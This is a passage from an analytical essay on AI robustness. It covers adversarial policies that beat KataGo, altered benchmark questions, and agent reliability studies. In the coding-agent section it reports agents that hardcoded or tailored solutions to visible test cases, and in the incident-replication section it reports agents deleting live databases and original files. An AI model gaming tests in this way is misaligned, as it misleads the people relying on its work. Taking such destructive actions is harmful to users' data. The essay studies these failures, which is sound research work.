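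Across 18 networks, those whose classes spread in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts. But the spread may partly be another measure of fragility rather than an explanation for it. A fragile network probably becomes confident after very small adjustments to the noise, so the images still look like noise and vary in almost every direction.

### A Go program that loses to a losing strategy

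Robustness might come with enough skill. Go programs are good candidates for this, because they play far better than people and train by playing against an opponent. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program only to beat it. This adversary could query a fixed copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network and could make only legal moves in the games.

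The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The team added a rule that blocked such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

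Looking ahead helped KataGo against adversarial play, but not enough. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions before each move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching 10 million positions for a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges.

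People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way.

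KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They retrained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause. Newly trained adversaries beat all three:

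| Defence | Search per move | Games a new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these adversaries used another version of the ring. The exception, which won 91% of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the variations about equally easy to handle, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular shapes rather than rings in general.

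The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The new adversary that won 81% at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096, although the last adversary from the training rounds still won 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Nobody can practise millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, so champions might also have exploitable habits that nobody has found. But a champion would not keep losing to a plan that amateurs can see through. High average strength therefore doesn't guarantee worst-case strength, even in a game with fixed rules and few legal moves.

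Language models have similar weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues, citing tests from 2024, list language models alongside image classifiers and Go programs as systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that reliable behaviour over all possible text and images may be even harder to achieve than robust image classification. It is also harder to measure, because no small limit like 8/255 separates changes that should not affect an answer from changes that should. Testers can therefore mostly report only how often a given group of attackers succeeded with a given effort. As with AutoAttack, a low success rate does not rule out that a better attacker could succeed more often.

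### Whether adversarial failure counts as brittleness

Lohn doubts that vulnerability to attack makes a system brittle. He points out that a car enthusiast can easily drain a car's brake fluid, yet people don't call cars brittle for that reason. Laws and ethical norms also discourage sabotage. He treats adversarial inputs as a special kind of out-of-distribution input and argues that most other kinds are easier to deal with, because natural conditions such as snowfall don't adapt to fool a classifier as an attacker does.

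Some of the evidence supports him. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. The network with zero robust accuracy still classified almost 95% of ordinary test images correctly. In the models that Corso and colleagues measured, adversarial robustness was largely independent of accuracy on shifted data, so a model's performance under attack is a poor predictor of how it will do at a new hospital.

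But draining the brake fluid damages the car, which would then fail for any driver on any road, whereas KataGo was undamaged and lost to legal moves. A closer comparison would be a car whose brakes fail whenever it crosses three bumps in a certain order. Sabotage also has to be done one car at a time, while every copy of a program has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on a public system and use it on a private one. Lohn himself observes, in discussing certification, that differences among human operators give some protection against fleet-wide failures. Identical copies of a model lack that protection.

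Salvatore and colleagues' results suggest a deeper objection, that adversarial inputs expose a faulty concept. A network that confidently labels noise as a cat has learned something different from what people mean by "cat", even if it labels nearly every photograph correctly. This difference matters for brittleness only if it also causes errors on inputs that occur without an attacker, and the weak correlations that Corso and colleagues found give little sign that it does.

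Much of the disagreement is about how often harmful inputs will occur, which determines how much they add to the overall failure rate. Harmful rings seem to have been rare in ordinary games, so they added little to KataGo's losses, but an opponent who knows the weakness can produce one in nearly every game. Lohn's analogy therefore suits a system whose inputs come from weather and sensors, such as a camera that monitors snow on a mountain road, but not a spam filter, because spammers choose its inputs and benefit when it fails. For systems like spam filters, testers should publish the accuracy under attack, the attack they used and the resources needed to develop it, and they should repeat the test when someone finds a better attack.

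## Altered versions of questions language models can answer

Text has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used in attacks on images, so testers of language models write the changes themselves. They take questions that a model answers correctly, alter them in ways that leave the right answer the same or change it predictably, and measure how far accuracy drops. Many researchers go further and conclude from a drop that the model had memorized the original questions.

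Suppose the original question is "A shop sells 12 pencils a day. How many does it sell in five days?" The answer is 60.

| Change | Altered question | Right answer | What a drop may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "What are the shop's five-day sales if it sells 12 pencils daily?" | 60 | The model depends on the phrasing |
| Surface details | Omar's shop sells 14 erasers a day for six days | 84 | The model had seen this particular question |
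| Irrelevant fact | Three of the pencils are slightly short | 60 | The model can't tell which facts matter |
| Changed rule | The shop is closed on days two and four | 36 | The model uses the familiar method without checking that it applies |

Changing a question's surface details is the cleanest way to test whether a model has stored the answer. A model that recalls 60 will get the eraser question wrong, while a model that knows how to multiply needs no new idea to solve it. A model that had never seen the original could still fail the closed-shop question, for a reason other than recall.

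### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Average scores fell from those on the original questions by between 0.3 percentage points, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 9.2. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the altered sets, often by more than one standard deviation. The team suggests that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data.

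The team also treats the spread between the 50 sets as a sign of fragility. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. But if a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Its best and worst scores out of 50 would typically be about 18 points apart. The observed spread shows that the models get some versions of a question right and others wrong, but mistakes scattered at random would produce at least as much variation.

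The lower average is better evidence of leakage, but the 21 models aren't 21 independent confirmations, because they all took the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than the altered ones, every model would seem to have memorized something. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original ranges to guard against this.

Adding an irrelevant fact lowered accuracy far more. One altered question asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Accuracy on such questions fell by up to 65 points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers). Showing the models worked examples of the same question didn't solve the problem.

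A reader could take the mention of small kiwis as a hint to leave them out, since people seldom mention a fact for no reason. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) largely avoided that ambiguity in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* by adding plainly unrelated sentences to mathematics problems. One of these, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, though a low error rate can double and still be low. The reasoning models they attacked included DeepSeek-R1, from 2025.

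### Rules that defeat the usual method

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 38, you add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and 4 left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. The answer is 84 instead of 83. Other tasks swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, or used an invented version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero.

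A model might fail such a task because it misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with much simpler questions that depend on the same rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9, where 20 follows 18. They also chose bases that kept the additions about equally difficult. GPT-4 did substantially and consistently worse under the changed rules, but the models still beat random guessing on most tasks. They concluded that the models had some general skill and also relied on narrow procedures that don't carry over.

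The drop in performance on base-9 addition shows that the models' skill depended on practice under the usual rule, which is brittleness. It does not show that they memorized the answers, since a practised procedure can also work less well when the rule changes. A person who has added in base 10 since childhood would be slower and less accurate in base 9 too, at least at first.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates simple changes to a problem from hard changes, which defeat the usual method. The team took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and wrote two new versions of each, one of each kind. In an invented example, the original problem asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x, which is 2. Replacing the expression with x + 4/x is a simple change, because the same method works and gives 4. Requiring x to be at least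 2 in the original problem is a hard change. The usual method still gives 2, but that value occurs at x = 1, which the new condition rules out, and the right answer is 2.5.

On the hard versions, accuracy fell by 16.5 points for OpenAI's o1-mini and by 12.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both reasoning models. Out of 279 problems, those drops amount to 46 and 36 problems, too many to attribute to chance. Some of the hard versions may be harder for anyone. But the team also found that models applied a learned method without checking whether it fitted, and that this got worse when the prompt included the original problem with its solution. Extra difficulty can't explain the worsening, because the altered problem was the same with and without the example.

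### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the correct option in multiple-choice questions styled after the US medical licensing exam, replacing it with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16.2 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 36.8 for GPT-4o and 38.2 for Meta's Llama 3.3.

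The facts about the patient stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the right diagnosis or treatment should have noticed that it was missing from the list. But the altered question also requires the model to reject every diagnosis or treatment listed, including one that is nearly right, whereas in the original it can pick the option that fits best. Exam-takers also learn that "none" is seldom the answer. A habit of choosing the best-looking option would produce the same drop in a model that had never seen any of the questions.

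We'd need doctors' scores on both versions to tell how much of the drop is due to the format. The two reasoning models lost much less than GPT-4o and Llama, so at least part of the weakness isn't shared by all language models. The drop matters in practice whatever its cause, because a patient's real condition may be missing from the list a doctor types in.

### Whether a drop from 95% to 91% exceeds chance

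Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 original questions correctly and 91 of the altered ones. If the two sets were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 100) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points. The drop of 4 points is only 1.1 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

Each altered question has its own original, so a better test uses only the pairs where the result changed. Suppose six answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the alteration had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Eight coin tosses split at least as unevenly as six to two about 29% of the time. Even if four answers had gone from right to wrong and none the other way, the probability would be 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold. So a drop of 4 questions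 in 100 is not convincing by itself, whatever the pattern of changes. With the same proportions, about 200 pairs would be enough to meet the threshold, and a tester would need about 400 for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

Testing altered versions of only the questions a model answered correctly can also exaggerate its brittleness. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on 90% of tries, whatever the wording. A tester asks each question once, keeps those the model got right, and alters them. The model's score on the kept originals is 100% because the tester discarded the wrong answers, while its score on the altered versions is about 90%. The score seems to drop by 10 points even though the alterations had no effect. The tester can correct for this by running the kept originals a second time and using the new score for the comparison.

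### What the wrong answers reveal

Testers can learn more about memorization from the wrong answers than from the size of the drop. If a model answers 60 to the question about erasers, it has probably recalled the pencil question, whereas an answer of 74 is probably an arithmetic error. In base 9, an answer of 83 suggests that the model used the base-10 procedure.

Testers can also check for the rival explanations. If the altered questions are ambiguous, careful people will disagree about the answers. If they're harder, people or models that never saw the originals will do worse on them too. A response that stops halfway through suggests that the model reached its output limit. Testers who report only the accuracies on the original and altered questions leave out most of this information.

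### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by a team at Apple that included several GSM-Symbolic researchers, tested reasoning models on four puzzles, making each one larger while keeping its rules the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more, and giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The team took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

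Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, whose first version listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author. The reply made three points:

1. The models had to write out every move, and large puzzles need more moves than fit in the permitted output.
2. Some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. With a boat for three, six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules, yet the models lost marks for failing to get them across.
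3. When asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

Lawsen later said that he wrote the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its second point is still right, and simple arithmetic can test the first. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The calculation assumes that each move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The output limit was about 64,000 tokens. The last column assumes a model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time.

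| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

The output limit can't explain the collapse, because the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, where the full list of moves fits easily. The limit rules out a full answer only for 13 disks or more. A constant 1% chance of error per move could explain the collapse without reasoning suddenly breaking down at some size, though not why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. The third point is weaker than it looks, because the program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and a model can recall it without being able to carry out the moves.

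*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages, which reduces the output needed at once. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. So the river-crossing collapse was mostly due to a fault in the test, while the Tower of Hanoi collapse was at least partly real. Neither result shows that the models had memorized the small puzzles.

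### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these studies used models that are now well out of date. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released an exam that tests current models on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families, each with one seed question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

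The exam uses three scores. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt. Family pass@4 measures whether the model can solve a family of four questions when it has four attempts. Family pass^4 measures whether it gets all four questions right on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The best five of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Faisal gives 80.5% for Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

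Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates can compound over many steps, though they compound less here than one might expect. Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its mistakes were independent, it would answer 16 questions in a row correctly about 70% of the time. Its actual score was 92.4%, because the mistakes are concentrated in a few families and it answers most of the others without error. For someone deciding where to use the model, this is better than the same number of mistakes scattered at random, provided they can find out which tasks are affected. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

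People did less well on the exam than its name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which the leading models beat. If the average covers the same four raters, one of them was wrong on more than a third of the seed questions. The average also doesn't measure how often a person would get 16 answers in a row right, so it can't be compared with the 92.4%.

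The selection of questions also favours people. While writing the exam in May and June 2026, the team kept a seed question only if people could solve it easily, a failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models' scores therefore measure performance on suspected weak spots and would probably be higher on a random sample of everyday questions. The weak spots are also shrinking. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress over the previous six months.

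Memorization probably doesn't explain the gap between the scores. The team wrote new seed questions and keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, so a model has little to recall for either a seed or its variants. But a model can score low on family pass^4 either because it gives different answers to the same question or because it fails when the question changes slightly. A model with only the first problem, which gets each version right on 95% of tries, would pass only about 44% of families. To separate the two problems, testers can compare how often a model gets a single question right four times with how often it does so for the whole family, and Kelly and colleagues compute both scores. Some gap between them is inevitable because a family is at least as hard to pass as any single question in it, so the gap is evidence of brittleness only if it is larger than the model's inconsistency would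 produce.

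## Repeated runs and changed conditions in AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a file system or a payment service, over many steps. Each step affects the next, so a small difference early on can make two runs of the same task diverge. An agent's mistakes can also do damage that a wrong exam answer can't, such as deleting files. Besides altering questions, testers therefore run the same task several times and change the software, tools and files that the agent works with.

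### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two scores summarize repeated attempts. If an agent completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 43%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests, while pass^k suits work where every attempt counts, such as handling refund requests.

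*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group of friends from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Each model worked in up to five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions) and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 62.5% of single attempts, on at least one of three attempts 75.1% of the time, and on all three 48.8% of the time.

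If Astra had the same 62.5% chance on every task, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.375³, or 94.7%, and pass^3 would be 0.625³, or 24.4%. The actual results look very different:

| Result of three attempts | Equal odds on every task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Some succeed, some fail | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| All fail | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra's failures cluster on particular tasks, as did the failures of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Humanity's First Exam. All three attempts had the same result about 74% of the time, so retrying helps less than one would expect from the single-attempt score.

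The grading causes some of the clustering. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts by all the models chose the right place, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent's note did not name the files behind its choice. An agent that habitually leaves out its sources will fail such a task every time. Without the criteria about sources, Astra's single-attempt score rises to 70.5%. The grader also adds some inconsistency. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models under test, graded 90 of the tasks. When the team repeated the automated grading on 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of Astra's mixed results may therefore reflect a change in the grader's verdict rather than in the agent's work.

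Switching harnesses seems to matter little on average, since the mean scores of the five harnesses ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. For individual models it can matter a lot. Muse Wonder Full, from Meta, scored 56.0% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, and Astra scored 65.3% and 55.4% in the same two. A company that reads a model's score in one harness and then installs it in another could be disappointed. (Several members of the team maintain OpenClaw, the harness with the highest average, but it led Pi by only 0.01 points.)

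### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with 12 metrics. It bases the four dimensions on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same |
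| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it will succeed |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is |

Outcome consistency uses p̂, the share of successful runs on one task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

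With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Five failures also score 1, because the metric measures repeatability, not skill. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still average 0.2.

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded requests with accuracy on the originals:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on original requests, 1)

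If accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, the score is 63/70, or 0.9. Because the score can't exceed 1, chance gains can't offset chance losses, so random variation alone pulls the average slightly below 1.

For calibration, the team sorts tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence. With N tasks in total and n of them in a given group,

calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

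Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 75% of them right. On another 40 tasks, it states 60% confidence and gets 65% right. Its calibration score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 0.89.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off random sampling, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reworded each request in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the tools and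 their data, and, after each task, asked the agents how confident they were.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled failed tools and changed formats well, but tolerance of rewording varied widely between models. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA their confidence became no better at separating successes from failures.

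One reason an agent can handle a broken tool but not a new phrasing may be that the injected faults were easy to get around. If each call fails 20% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that tries up to three times gets no response in only 0.8% of cases. An agent that misunderstands a reworded request gets no error message and no second try. The high scores therefore show that agents cope with brief faults, but not how they would do if a tool stayed broken or returned wrong data.

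The formula for outcome consistency may also explain part of the flat trend in consistency. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80%, its accuracy quadruples, but its long-run outcome consistency is 0.36 both before and after. The results on rewording use a different formula, so they aren't affected.

Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. They used two benchmarks with only one harness each and had a language model judge safety. Other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. They also turned off random sampling, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leaders on ShellBench.

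Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. They accept that perfect accuracy would make this unnecessary, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and well calibrated if it states full confidence. But current agents are far from perfect, and new benchmarks get harder as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can behave very differently. One might always fail on the same tasks, which a company can find and assign to people, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

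On ShellBench, Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on nearly the same share of single attempts, 47.4% and 47.0%. The difference in consistency was modest, with Muse Wonder Full succeeding three times out of three on 26.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 29.4%. The objection is partly right in the long run, because consistency has to rise as success rates approach 100%, but how close to 100% they need to be depends on the job. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work, but a poor choice to work alone.

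### Passing the visible tests

Developers usually test an agent on examples before releasing it, and the agent then has to handle cases they never saw. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this gap when the developer is itself an AI. They asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In most tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases on which it could test its work. The team then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases, scored from 0 to 100.

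In 11 runs, a coding agent built an agent from scratch that scored at least 90 on the visible cases. The agents built in these runs averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One coding agent had written its two visible cases into the program.

Overfitting (tailoring a system to the given examples) explains only part of this gap. The new cases deliberately test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so an unfinished agent can do well on the examples and badly on the new cases. Many of the agents also didn't run properly. Of 270 recorded runs on new cases, 157 failed basic checks, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time.

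Five tasks offer a fairer comparison, because the coding agent started with a working agent to improve and the visible and new cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the new ones. Some of this gap arose because the team kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. But the team also found solutions tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. In one of those runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that recognized the visible types of task by keyword. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the new ones.

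Repeating the whole build also gave widely different results. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one of the tasks three times under the same conditions, and the finished agents scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A customer who commissions one agent could get a score anywhere in that range, and good results on the visible cases would not show whether the agent was a strong or a weak one. Customers who delegate such work should hold back some cases of their own for a final test.

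### Incidents with and without the suspected cause

Benchmarks contain the conditions their designers thought of. Reports of real incidents point to other conditions, but seldom prove what caused the harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that tests the suspected cause of a reported incident. It rebuilds the incident with artificial data in two versions that are meant to differ only in that cause, and runs agents on both.

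In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared one database. In a reconstruction of the incident, a user asks the agent to fix a search function. The program's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work deletes 1,206 records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Agents deleted the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

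The team made 48 such replications of incidents in which nobody attacked the agent, and ran each model three times in every version:

| Model | Harm with the suspected cause | Harm without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 0% |

This is unusually direct evidence of brittleness, because the same agent given the same request does almost no harm until one feature of its surroundings changes. But the rates apply only where the hazard is present. Nobody knows how common these hazards are, and incidents that reach the news aren't a random sample of them.

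The harm was also concentrated in particular incidents. The team tested two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on reconstructions of ten incidents involving destructive actions. In one, the agent copies placeholder files, which stand in for photos stored online, and then deletes the originals. Both products did this in all three of their runs. Neither product did any harm in its 27 runs of the other nine incidents. An average harm rate therefore depends heavily on which incidents the testers choose.

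To find out why agents took the harmful step, the team returned to the replications in which each model had failed most often, most of which had no attacker, and added a short note after every tool output. With a neutral note, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. A note that stated only the hazard reduced this to 58% to 82%. When the note also gave the consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%. Sonnet could therefore nearly always avoid the harm when told the consequence, but an agent that needs such a note is still brittle, because whoever writes the note has to know about the hazard in advance.

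AI agents also built the replications, and code and other models checked them. A different model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, and in five of those cases the incident happened again in one version but not the other. A single rebuilt incident is therefore weak evidence, but the difference between the two columns of the table is large and appears in all five models.

### Longer tasks and the constant-hazard model

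Testers can also vary task length. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against task length. An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its fitted success rate is 50% and 80%.

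The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent may have the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. This is a constant hazard, like that of a radioactive atom. If h is the 50% horizon, then

success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

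Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.322h, where h is the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The 50% horizon was therefore 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with the 3.1 times that the constant-hazard model predicts. For earlier models, Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long.

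The hazard may fall as a task goes on. An agent might misread the instructions and fail early, for instance, but be fairly safe once it has understood them. Ord himself changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that hazard rates probably do decline, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Researchers describe a changing hazard with a Weibull curve:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. Opus 4.5's two horizons correspond to a κ of about 0.48. Hamilton (2026), cited in the same paper, found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

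But a curve can also have this shape if the hazard never changes within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 500 hours on half the tasks and 37 minutes on the other half. On 27-minute tasks, it succeeds on nearly 100% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 80% overall. On 289-minute tasks, it succeeds on 99% and less than 1%, or about 50% overall. This invented agent matches both of Opus 4.5's horizons, even though its hazard is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that we cannot distinguish the two explanations using a curve drawn across different tasks.

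Faulty tasks could have a similar effect. If bad instructions or grading errors made 16% of tasks impossible at any length, an agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of about 6.4 hours on the rest would also match both horizons. Errors on that scale are plausible, given that τ-bench had faults in nearly half of its airline tasks. The fitting method may also contribute, because METR reads both horizons off one smooth curve. A few successes on very long tasks make that curve flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even when the agent does no worse on short tasks.

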